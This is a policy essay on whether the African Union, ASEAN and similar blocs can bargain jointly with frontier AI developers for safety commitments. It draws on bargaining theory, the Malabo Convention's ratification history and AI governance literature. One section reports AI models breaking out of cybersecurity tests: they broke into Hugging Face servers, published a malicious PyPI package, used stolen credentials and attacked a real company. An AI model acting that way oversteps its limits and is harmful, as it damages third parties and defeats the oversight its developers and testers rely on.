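# Regional Blocs and Frontier AI Safety: Whether the African Union, ASEAN and Similar Groups Can Bargain Together with AI Developers

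## What frontier developers control and what regional blocs want from them

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, almost all of these companies are based in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) or China (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot). Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments can neither license one nor inspect its models before release.

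A regional bloc is a standing organisation of neighbouring states with its own treaty and decision procedure, such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). By acting jointly, a bloc might win safety commitments from developers that no member could win alone. It could set conditions on sales in its territory and on the data centres it hosts, buy as a group, or run shared institutes that test models. Safety here covers testing, security, incident reporting and limits on dangerous capabilities. Blocs often care more about cheap access, local industry and models that work in local languages than about safety, and a developer can grant all of those without making a model any safer.

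### How a model reaches Lagos or Jakarta

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through the developer's own app or website. A local firm that wants to build a product on the model pays for a programming interface that lets its software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude models to customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, according to The AI Report's *Amazon Bedrock Expands Cross-Region Access to Anthropic Claude Models*. In all three cases, the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and either can tighten the safeguards or cut the customer off.

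The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model without asking. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) classifies most US frontier labs as closed and finds open weights more common among Chinese labs. The split is not strictly national, since Google releases the open-weight Gemma models. In Uganda, the multilingual model Sunflower runs on Alibaba's Qwen 3, but its developer turned to Gemma for newer work because the smaller Gemma models need less computing power, fit on phones and can handle speech. Munga reads this as a choice based on cost and fit, with little loyalty to either country.

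A bloc bargaining over safety with an open-weight developer has to get what it wants before the weights are published, because the developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. A developer that hosts its own model can still patch or withdraw it after release.

### What only the developer decides

Developers choose what to train, which dangers to test for, which safeguards to install, which customers to accept and which accidents to disclose. According to an essay published in early 2025 by Brookings, a US research institute, this control affects African safety researchers because developers alone decide which parts of a model to share and with whom. In the essay, Sienka Dounia, one of these researchers, reports meeting scepticism when requesting access.

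Governments tend to notice first whether a developer makes its models available in their country. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the places where the company supports its programming interface and warns that use from anywhere else may get an account blocked or suspended. Until September 2026, Anthropic's list left out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a country of more than 100 million people. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) recounts that a Congolese organisation campaigned publicly for access, the digital economy ministry made what it called official outreach to Anthropic, and the ministry then announced that Claude was available. Neither side explained the original exclusion or the reversal. This is one writer's account on a personal blog, but it describes a single country dealing with a developer on its own and getting access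 on terms that nobody has published.

Access can also depend on who the customer is. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use that model, which has strong cybersecurity abilities.

The developer's own government can overrule all of this, so an American developer can keep a promise to a foreign bloc only if the US government lets it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after a US export control directive ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On June 30, Willison (2026) quoted a notice that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls.

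### Why countries without developers have a stake

A developer's accidents can harm a country that is not on the developer's list. Two disclosures in July 2026, both about evaluations, illustrated this. Evaluations are structured tests of a model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or safeguard failures.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). During a cybersecurity test, its models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). African developers who build on Qwen or Gemma have an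 interest in that platform being secure.

Ten days after the disclosure, Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned organisations to strengthen authentication and restrict outbound connections. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) lists only one source, an article in a trade publication. This suggests, but does not prove, that Thailand had no better channel to OpenAI.

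The OpenAI case prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In a separate case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic could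 reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic first judged these to be mostly operational failures, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised that view in September. In the follow-up, Anthropic reported that it had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real, and that the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

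Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell which countries they were in. But people around the world use PyPI, and a malicious package on it harms whoever installs it.

Countries also differ in how well they can prepare. In June 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to an earlier Mythos model, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Those organisations can look for holes in their own systems before attackers with similar tools do. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) frames the issue as who gets early warning and who can prepare before risks spread. In cybersecurity, at least, access to a model can itself be a safety measure, so what blocs want for protection overlaps with what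 they want for development.

### The commitments a bloc could ask for

Five requests follow fairly directly from these events and from the African literature on AI safety.

- Evaluation before release, with the results open to the bloc before the model goes on sale there. The details of the tests matter a great deal. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When it later rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.
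- Tests in regional languages. Developers test mostly in English, as the Brookings essay points out, so a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard could go unseen in Hausa or Javanese. This is a different request from better coverage of those languages, whose absence from large models Adegoke (2026), in *AI’s uncertain opportunity for Africa*, describes as a major concern for the continent's policymakers.
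- Notice of incidents, within a fixed time, to a national or regional response team. Anthropic moved fast once it looked: it identified three cases on July 24, told its testing partner and the affected organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. Yet the earliest of those cases dated from April, and a fourth, found only in August, dated from January. A deadline that starts at discovery would have done nothing about those months, so a useful commitment would also oblige the developer to monitor its tests.
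- Security standards for test environments and for the storage of model weights. At present the conditions mostly run the other way: each organisation admitted to Mythos in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.
- Access for outside testers. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, shows how far this can go. METR may read transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. Outside testing carries its own danger, however. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

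An open-weight developer could accept only some of these requests. It can evaluate a model in Swahili before publishing it, but it cannot detect incidents when other people run the model on their own computers.

### How high African governments rank the risk

African governments probably would not use much bargaining power on these requests. The best evidence is from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026), which examines what governments on the continent say about AI in public. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten states and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Iluobe and Selvan judged this collection too small and too mixed for automated text analysis, so they read each document in full and coded it by hand for tone and for its emphasis on development and on safety.

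Every strategy scored high for its emphasis on development, but scores for safety varied. Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union scored medium-high, and South Africa scored medium. The other six (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania) scored low. Speeches emphasized safety less than strategies did. Ethiopia dropped from medium-high in its strategy to low in its speeches, and Nigeria dropped from high to medium. Of the ten governments whose speeches were scored, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda scored low.

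The safety code also covered ethics, privacy and general risk management, so a high score did not mean that governments worried much about frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened oversight and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Governments wrote about the proximate risks but hardly mentioned the structural ones.

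One explanation is that safety is a luxury for states short of electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan grant this some force but call it incomplete, because several of the harms have already occurred and large technology firms help decide which issues governments prioritize. They add the more practical reason that disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation, whereas dependence on a foreign developer does not.

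The scores deserve some caution because they rest on two authors' reading, with no reported measure of agreement between them, and because public statements are an imperfect guide to what a ministry would ask for in private. The results are probably also too favorable, since most African states have no AI strategy at all and the sample covers the most engaged ones.

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), a group of mostly African researchers, had already argued that low attention to AI safety does not mean low exposure to AI's risks. They accept that governments have neglected safety and document this with an index of responsible AI. Of 41 African countries assessed, only 11 (26.8%) showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, by government or anyone else. Only Kenya combined government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state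 groups. But they argue that lower adoption of AI does not make a country safer if its institutions and computer systems are easier to damage.

They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, following the International AI Safety Report of 2025. As an example of malicious use, they cite an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments and articles written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI disclosed in its own threat reporting. They also warn that AI programming tools can find weaknesses in poorly defended government websites. Malfunction includes models that fail because their training data come mainly from Europe and America. The systemic risks include electronic waste and the loss of outsourcing jobs in Kenya and Ghana.

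That is a much broader idea of safety than the five commitments above, and the breadth is a disadvantage in negotiation. Segun and colleagues propose an African safety institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, both of which bear on frontier models. They also propose public education about AI, which a developer could fund without changing how it tests or secures its models. The two papers overlap most on cybersecurity. In Iluobe and Selvan's terms, a model that breaks out of a test is a structural concern, but for the victim it is an ordinary computer intrusion, which African governments already consider their responsibility. An African bloc would therefore probably find it easier to agree on incident notification and security standards than on limits to what developers may train.

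### The blocs

The blocs that might make such requests differ greatly in size and wealth. The figures below are rounded and date from about 2025, with output in US dollars at market exchange rates.

| Bloc | Members | Population | Economic output | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 | 1.5 billion | $3 trillion | Addis Ababa |
| ASEAN | 11 | 690 million | $4 trillion | Jakarta |
| European Union | 27 | 450 million | $20 trillion | Brussels |
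| Gulf Cooperation Council | 6 | 60 million | $2.3 trillion | Riyadh |
| Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | 15 | 19 million | $0.14 trillion | Georgetown |

Timor-Leste joined ASEAN as its eleventh member in October 2025. The table includes the European Union for comparison, as the only bloc listed with a binding AI law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 as non-binding guidance. The African Union has more than three times the European Union's population but about a seventh of its economic output, and a company that sells subscriptions will look mainly at output.

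## When acting together gives countries more bargaining power

A bloc's economic output matters to a developer mainly because of the profit the developer expects to earn there. A bloc that can threaten to take this profit away has leverage, which is the ability to change what a developer does by controlling something it wants. Combining ten small markets does not always make the threat proportionately stronger, and sometimes it adds nothing.

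### When a developer gives in

Suppose a bloc tells a developer to meet a safety demand or leave the market. A developer that cares only about money will accept if

q × V > C + D

Here V is the profit the developer would lose if the bloc excluded it, and q is the developer's estimate of the chance that the bloc would do so. C is the cost of complying, and D is the expected cost of other jurisdictions copying the demand.

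The numbers in this example are invented. Ten states are each worth $10 million in profit to a developer. Meeting the demand costs $50 million whether one state or all ten make it, and D is zero.

| States taking part | V ($ million) | q | q × V ($ million) | Does the developer accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | No |
| 9 | 90 | 0.6 | 54 | Yes |
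| 8 | 80 | 0.6 | 48 | No |
| 7 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 | No |

One state's threat to exclude the developer fails even if the developer is certain that the state will carry it out. A joint threat by all ten states succeeds if the developer thinks exclusion is more likely than not. If three of them defect, the remaining seven succeed only if the developer puts the probability of exclusion above 0.71.

Acting together helps here only because the cost of complying is fixed. If the demand instead cost $5 million per state, the comparison would be 10q against 5 for one state and 100q against 50 for ten. In both cases q would have to be above one half, so the bloc would gain nothing. Pooling therefore suits demands that a developer can meet once for everybody, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or securing its test environments. It helps less with tests in local languages,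 because each added language raises the cost.

D can make a demand fail that would otherwise succeed. If D were $20 million, the ten states at q = 0.6 would be setting $60 million against $70 million. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a defence that negotiators everywhere use: "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." This defence is strongest for duties a developer would have to repeat in each jurisdiction, such as hosting inspectors. If a single test report would satisfy every government that copied the demand, D is close to zero.

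Schelling also observed that this defence depends on publicity, because nobody can copy a concession they have not heard of. A bloc could therefore lower D by keeping the terms secret, but then outsiders could not check whether the developer was keeping a safety promise.

In practice a bloc would have to guess most of these quantities. The developer knows C and has a reason to exaggerate it.

### How two sides split the gains

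The condition covers a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. To work out how much a bloc could get by negotiating instead, economists usually start from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining, fully know each other's preferences, and could both gain from a deal. He set the value of having no deal at zero for each of them and showed, from a few further assumptions, that they would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. If they can pay each other in money, each makes the same money profit.

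A side's outside option is what it gets without an agreement. Inderst explains in *The Economics of Buyer Power* that the two sides bargain only over what remains after subtracting both outside options from the total. Suppose a deal is worth 100 and neither side has an alternative, so each gets 50. If the developer could earn 40 by selling the same capacity to someone else, only 60 is left to share equally, so the developer gets 70 and the bloc gets 30. If the bloc also has an alternative worth 20, perhaps an open-weight model, the developer gets 60 and the bloc gets 40.

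This arithmetic may overstate how much bargaining power a weak alternative gives. A developer that would get 50 from an even split has no reason to leave for an alternative worth 40, so the bloc could ignore a threat to do so.

Nash's method also covers deals in which no money changes hands, and most safety commitments would be deals of this kind. In his example, Bill and Jack swap several belongings, including Bill's book and Jack's pen. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. A bloc should likewise look for commitments that benefit it much more than they burden the developer. Prompt notice of incidents is probably one such commitment, at least for a developer that already monitors its own tests.

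The argument so far does not depend on the bloc's size. If each of the ten invented states bargained separately over its $10 million and got half, it would receive $5 million, the same as if they bargained together over $100 million, got half and split it equally.

### When a bigger buyer gets better terms

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, found that the effect of a merger on buyers' bargaining position depends on how the seller's surplus grows with the amount it sells. Merging strengthens buyers' position if each additional unit adds less surplus than the one before (a concave surplus), and weakens it if each additional unit adds more (a convex surplus). If the surplus grows in a straight line, merging has no effect on bargaining.

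This is because each buyer negotiates as though everyone else had already reached a deal. A small buyer therefore bargains over only the last unit sold. If the surplus is concave, meaning each additional unit adds less value than the one before, the seller loses little when that sale falls through. A large buyer bargains over the last several units, including more valuable ones that the seller is less willing to lose.

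Normann, Ruffle and Snyder tested this in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (2021), using a laboratory experiment with 72 people playing for cash. Each market had one seller, two small buyers who wanted one unit each, and a large buyer who wanted two. Every unit was worth 100 to its buyer, and producing all four cost the seller 80. In one version the units cost 0, 5, 15 and 60 in turn, which makes the surplus concave. In another every unit cost 20, and in a third the units cost 60, 15, 5 and 0 in turn.

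With rising costs, a small buyer has to cover the cost of the last unit, which is 60. The large buyer has to cover the last two units, which cost 15 and 60, an average of 37.5. The large buyer should therefore pay over a third less per unit. In the experiment, large buyers bid only 12% less on average. With constant or falling costs, large and small buyers bid almost the same. The experiment supports the theory on when size helps, but the discount was much smaller than predicted.

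Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Chipty and Snyder (1999) used advertising revenue to estimate the surplus of companies that supply programmes to American cable operators, and found it convex. They inferred that operators merged to become more efficient, since merging would not have helped them bargain. But Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016) estimated that large television distributors such as Comcast negotiate content fees about 25% lower than smaller ones do. These results are easier to reconcile because Chipty and Snyder had no data on the prices that operators paid. Large distributors may also get discounts for reasons unrelated to the curvature of suppliers' surplus. Inderst mentions that a large buyer can more credibly threaten to switch to another source, and can do so at a lower cost per unit.

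Another objection to applying the result to countries is that it assumes small buyers already bargain, whereas a small state usually takes the developer's standard terms or goes without. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) models public buyers who must accept the going price when they buy separately and can negotiate only when they buy together. There, pooling lowers prices however the seller's costs change with volume, and the paper's data on medicine purchases also show lower prices with pooling. This seems closer to the position of most African Union members, for whom the main benefit of a bloc might be being able to negotiate at all.

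Being large can also weaken a buyer's bargaining position. Raskovich (2003), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position*, considered sellers with high fixed costs and a buyer so important that the seller would not produce without it. If the other buyers' payments do not cover the costs, that buyer must make up the difference or get nothing, and the seller can exploit this. Frontier models have very high fixed costs, but neither the African Union nor ASEAN buys enough that a developer would cancel a model without it. The problem is more likely to arise with work that only the bloc wants, such as safety tests in Hausa and Amharic, where a developer could reasonably ask the bloc to pay the full cost.

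### Scarce compute and the waiting list

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, could make a developer's surplus concave, meaning that each additional sale adds less to it than the one before. *Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) showed that large buyers can get better terms from a supplier whose capacity is limited or whose costs rise at an increasing rate with output. One reason is that the supplier's alternative if talks fail is worth less when the buyer is large.

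In another invented case, a developer has enough compute to serve 100 units of demand, and customers wanting 10 more units are waiting to buy at the same price. If a country that buys 2 units leaves, the developer serves someone from the waiting list and loses nothing. If there are seven such countries, none of them has any leverage alone. But if all seven leave together, they free 14 units, and the waiting list takes only 10, so 4 go unsold.

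The seven countries have gained leverage by acting together, but much less than their purchases would suggest. Without a waiting list, their joint departure would have cost the developer 14 units of sales. Scarcity increases the advantage of a bloc over acting alone, but it also reduces the loss the bloc can threaten. Five of these countries acting together would have no more leverage than one, because customers on the waiting list could buy everything they gave up. A developer can also use spare chips for research, which has the same effect as a longer waiting list.

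Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 suggest that compute was scarce. The company planned to spend up to $567 billion on it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Demand had already exceeded the capacity it had under long-term contract, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put its purchases of costlier short-term compute at $5 billion in a single quarter. The investment research firm Sacra calculated that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to the short-term purchases.

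Those are signs of rising marginal cost. If a small customer leaves, the developer can cut its most expensive compute first, but if a bloc leaves, the developer may run out of expensive compute to cut and start losing sales that cost little to supply. The figures are only suggestive because the spending includes more than the cost of serving customers.

The scarcity may not last. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to large payments for cloud capacity while its customers are free to leave. If demand slows, the developer will have no waiting list and will have to pay even for unused chips, so each lost customer would cost it nearly all of that customer's revenue. Each country's V would be higher than under scarcity, but a bloc's V would be only about the sum of its members' Vs. Pooling would therefore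 help mainly with demands that have a fixed cost, as in the first example.

### The bloc's own loss

Excluding a developer also hurts the countries that do it. Local firms lose software they have built products on, and students and civil servants lose a tool they use. In cybersecurity, the threat may even undermine its purpose, since access to a strong model helps defend against attacks.

The developer can see all this. Once it has refused a demand, the bloc must either accept those losses or back down, and backing down will often look better. Schelling distinguished between announcing what one would want to do anyway and threatening what one would rather not do. A bloc that believes a model is dangerous has its own reasons to keep it out, so the developer should take its warning seriously. A bloc that is content with the model and only wants faster incident reports is in a much weaker position.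 Many useful safety demands are of this second kind, and q may be low for them however large the bloc is.

One way to raise q is to have a good alternative, such as the open-weight models that Ugandan developers already build on. But a bloc that switched to open-weight models might win its dispute with one company and leave its users with a model that is harder to fix.

Countries can also strengthen their bargaining position by making it difficult for themselves to back down. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or nothing. Similarly, if a statute bars any model that has not passed a specified test, and only a vote of several parliaments can change it, officials negotiating with a developer cannot waive the test. Schelling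 made the same point about American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed in advance.

He also noted that when unions pool their strike funds, each has less reason to avoid a strike. The equivalent for a bloc would be a common fund to compensate the members that lose most when a model is withdrawn.

Commitments of this kind carry a serious risk because both sides can make them. If a developer has publicly ruled out special terms for any region and a bloc has passed a law requiring them, the bloc ends up without the developer's models, which neither side wanted.

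A smaller threat may work better than a large one. In the example of the ten invented states, if the developer puts the chance of a complete ban at only 0.4, its expected loss is $40 million. That is less than the $50 million cost of agreeing, so it refuses. If the states threaten only to stop government purchases, the profit at stake might fall to $60 million. But ministries can switch suppliers with less disruption than a whole economy can, so the developer might put the chance at 0.9. Its expected loss would then be $54 million, and it would accept.

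### Free-riding and separate deals

All members benefit from a successful threat, but the burden of making it falls unevenly, and a member that stays out may bear none of it. Inderst notes that when buyers push down a price by holding back their demand, other buyers benefit too. The spillover is often larger with safety. If a developer secures its test environments because an African bloc insisted, Brazil and any African state that refused to take part are safer too.

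The table above shows how this can make a coalition fail. At q = 0.6, nine states are enough, so any one of the ten can drop out, keep its access whatever happens and still get the safer model. If two states reason this way, only eight remain and the demand fails.

The benefits of some commitments are easier to restrict to participating countries. A developer can send incident notices and evaluation results only to the members that took part, which gives states a reason to join. But it cannot secure its model weights for only some countries, so members that stay out benefit too.

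Developers can exploit these divisions. In the invented example, complying costs the developer $50 million. The developer could instead offer three of the ten states free subscriptions for their schools, at a cost of $2 million per state. It would then spend $6 million and face an expected loss of $42 million from the other seven, for a total of $48 million, so refusing the demand would be cheaper than complying. The true saving would probably be larger, because the developer would doubt that the other seven would go through with a ban once three members had left. People in those seven countries could also buy access through resellers in the three that settled, which would reduce the profit at stake.

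Accepting the offer may be sensible for each of the three states. The subscriptions are certain, and a government that suspects its neighbours of negotiating privately has good reason to settle first. Because African governments mostly put development first, a developer would have plenty of cheap things to offer them. Members can reduce the danger of separate deals by agreeing beforehand that none of them will negotiate alone, but the agreement needs some penalty for breaking it.

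### Cooperation without a threat

Countries can also gain from acting together when they cannot force a developer to do anything. The simplest gain comes from sharing a fixed cost. Schelling gave the example of a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two neighbours. Neither would dig it alone, but together they would get $1,600 of value for $1,000. Similarly, a laboratory that tests models in regional languages may be too expensive for any one ministry but worth building for ten.

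Schelling was less confident about jobs that one person has to do. Running a scout troop might take 10 hours a week, while each neighbour thinks the troop is worth only 8 hours of his time. They would all be better off if one of them ran it and the others repaid him, but they may never arrange the repayment. A shared laboratory has to be in one country, which gets the jobs and the expertise, while the others have to keep paying for it.

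A bloc can also save the developer money. Suppose ten states each require their own safety report, and each report costs $8 million. If they agree to accept one common report costing $50 million, the developer saves $30 million and has a reason to cooperate without being threatened. The common report could also be more thorough than any of the ten it replaces. But this works only where states already have requirements or the developer expects them soon, because replacing ten non-binding strategies with one saves the developer very little.

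Finally, a bloc can give a developer a single point of contact. A company that discovers a breach is more likely to alert one regional office than 55 national response teams, some of which it has never dealt with. The office would need secure systems and its members' permission to receive confidential information on their behalf. A bloc can arrange both without any power over the developer. A country like Thailand might then learn of a model's escape from the regional office instead of the trade press.

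## How the African Union, ASEAN and other blocs take decisions that bind their members

A bloc might want every frontier developer that sells in its territory to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its threat to exclude developers that refuse will have little force unless it can legally require companies to report. The European Union can impose that requirement with one law, but in the African Union and ASEAN, each member government has to do most of the work of making it law.

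### One law for 27 countries

In the EU, the European Commission, the bloc's executive, would draft a regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, would then vote on it. The Council could approve it with the support of only 15 of the 27 governments, provided they represented at least 65% of the EU's population. The regulation would then apply in all 27 countries, including those whose ministers voted against it, without needing approval from national parliaments. National courts would have to follow it even where it conflicted with national law.

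The EU's AI Act, a regulation of this kind, took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. This was possible because EU members had already given up part of their lawmaking power by treaty.

### How the African Union decides

The African Union Commission, the bloc's secretariat in Addis Ababa, would probably write the first draft of the 72-hour rule. A committee of ministers responsible for communications would review it, followed by the members' ambassadors and then the Executive Council, which consists mostly of foreign ministers. The Assembly of heads of state would make the final decision by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

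Under its rules of procedure, the African Union's Assembly can issue regulations and directives, which bind members, as well as non-binding recommendations, declarations and resolutions. But even a regulation only obliges governments to take the necessary measures at home, and the African Union has no agency that could fine OpenAI. The Assembly can sanction members that ignore its decisions, though it has mostly used sanctions against governments that seized power in coups or failed to pay their contributions.

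Governments that want firmer obligations usually write a treaty. For the 72-hour rule, the steps would be:

1. The Assembly adopts the text, which binds nobody yet.
2. Governments sign it to show that they intend to join.
3. Each government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often from parliament, and deposits its ratification with the African Union. Ratification is the national act by which a state becomes bound by a treaty it has signed. A state that never signed can join by acceding, which has the same effect.
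4. The treaty enters into force after a set number of ratifications, but only for the states that have joined.
5. Each of those states changes its own law to match.
6. A national regulator applies that law to the developer.

A developer has no duty in a country that stops at step 4 or earlier. If the country stops at step 5, the developer has a duty but will face few consequences for ignoring it.

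Some of Africa's sub-regional communities have stronger powers. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) can adopt regulations that apply directly in its member states, and its heads of state can adopt supplementary acts, which become part of its treaty. Acts of the East African Community's regional assembly become law in all eight member states, but any head of state can stop a bill by refusing assent.

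Members do not always carry out binding decisions. In 2010, ECOWAS leaders adopted a supplementary act that required every member to pass a data protection law and set up an authority to enforce it. More than a decade later, Liberia and Sierra Leone had done neither.

### What happened to the Malabo Convention

The African Union has taken one digital treaty through most of these steps. The Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. The drafting dates from 2011, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. The Assembly adopted the text on June 27, 2014, and Senegal was the first country to ratify it, in 2016. Mauritania supplied the last of the 15 ratifications it needed in May 2023, and the convention entered into force on June 8, 2023, nearly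 nine years after adoption.

A July status list (African Union, 2024) shows 21 signatures and 16 ratifications of the Malabo Convention. Thirteen states had signed without ratifying, and 26 had done neither. By 2026, 20 of the 55 member states had ratified it, according to *The Malabo Convention*, a Youth Democracy Cohort campaign page that urges governments to join.

Which states are missing matters more for bargaining than how many. In July 2024, South Africa, Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, Morocco, Kenya and Ethiopia were all outside the convention. Together they produce more than half of the continent's economic output. If the same states had joined the 72-hour rule at the same pace, it would have covered Mauritius and Togo after ten years but not the markets a developer would least want to lose.

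Ratification can stall, as it did in Kenya. The Cabinet approved the convention in 2025, but the National Assembly still had not done so in September 2026 (Naliaka, 2026, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*). Naliaka describes a policy brief that attributes part of the delay to a widespread belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern than the treaty. That belief is reasonable, since the treaty was drafted in 2011, and a treaty on frontier models would go out of date much faster.

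Low capacity is not a full explanation either. Benin, Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Tunisia had signed the Malabo Convention but not ratified it by July 2024, yet all four joined a rival treaty, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, between December 2023 and June 2024 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). The Budapest Convention gives police a way to request electronic evidence from the United States and most of Europe. These governments could evidently complete the paperwork for a cyber treaty, and perhaps they prioritized the one with more immediate practical benefits.

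A state that ratifies the Malabo Convention commits to bringing its laws into line with it, but Youth Democracy Cohort notes that critics object to the lack of a mechanism for monitoring whether states do so. It also says the convention needs adapting to AI. Parties could propose an amendment on AI incidents, but the amendment would probably need a new round of national approvals.

A newer treaty, the Protocol on Digital Trade, may fit AI better. The African Union's Assembly adopted it in February 2024 as part of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the Union's project for a single market. Eight annexes followed a year later. One covers emerging technologies. Another concerns the public-interest reasons for which a state may require a company to disclose source code, which could affect what an African regulator may ask to inspect. The protocol takes effect after 22 ratifications,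 seven more than the Malabo Convention needed, but states may ratify a trade treaty faster because exporters have a direct interest in it.

### Strategies, declarations and the Africa AI Council

African governments have so far avoided treaties on AI. The Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages members to write national strategies, train people and build institutions, but it is not legally binding. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, is also non-binding. Its most prominent promise was a $60 billion fund for African AI, to come from public, private and philanthropic money.

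The same summit endorsed an Africa AI Council, which is not an organ of the African Union. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries with companies and other partners, conceived the council, according to Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. Smart Africa worked with Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Kenyan technology firm Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, to develop the council's strategy and provide its secretariat. In November 2025 Smart Africa presented 15 "exceptional leaders" at its summit in Guinea, as Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* reported. They were apparently the council's first members.

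Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the council had no public agenda and would probably avoid positions that relied heavily on regulation, because it emphasized innovation. They wanted it to convene a working group on AI safety and security, which would form a common African view and represent the continent abroad. A permanent task force would then check whether models in use met safety standards. The council could set up both without a treaty, and a task force with good testers might find problems that a developer would want to fix. But it would have to persuade national regulators one by one to keep an unsafe model off the market.

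### Consensus in ASEAN

ASEAN's charter, in force since 2008, makes consultation and consensus the basis of every decision. If members cannot agree, the question goes to the leaders' summit, which also works by consensus. The charter commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, so ASEAN has no inspectors to check whether a member such as Vietnam enforces a common rule. It also has no court with power over companies. ASEAN has a procedure for economic disputes between member states, but the Philippines went to the World Trade Organization when it objected to Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes in 2008.

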